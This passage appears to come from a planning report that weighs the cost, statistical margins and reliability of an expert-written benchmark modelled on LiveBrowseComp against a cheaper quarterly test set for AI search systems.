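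**The expert-written set** follows LiveBrowseComp on a smaller scale. The five hours per question include 90 minutes for three people to attempt it and three and a half hours for writing and checking. Subject experts would probably charge more than the rate used here. The margin would be about 12 points with one attempt at each question and 9 with four, under Miller's assumptions. One wrong reference answer moves the score by up to 1.7 points, so every answer needs careful checking. The team will learn more from reading the 60 search logs for each system than from comparing the scores.

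A team that can afford only one test set should choose the quarterly one, unless it mainly compares retrievers. Each quarterly edition costs about $1,200, not counting the cost of running the systems, and a person has read every question. If two systems score within 5 points of each other, the team should report a tie or run each question several more times.
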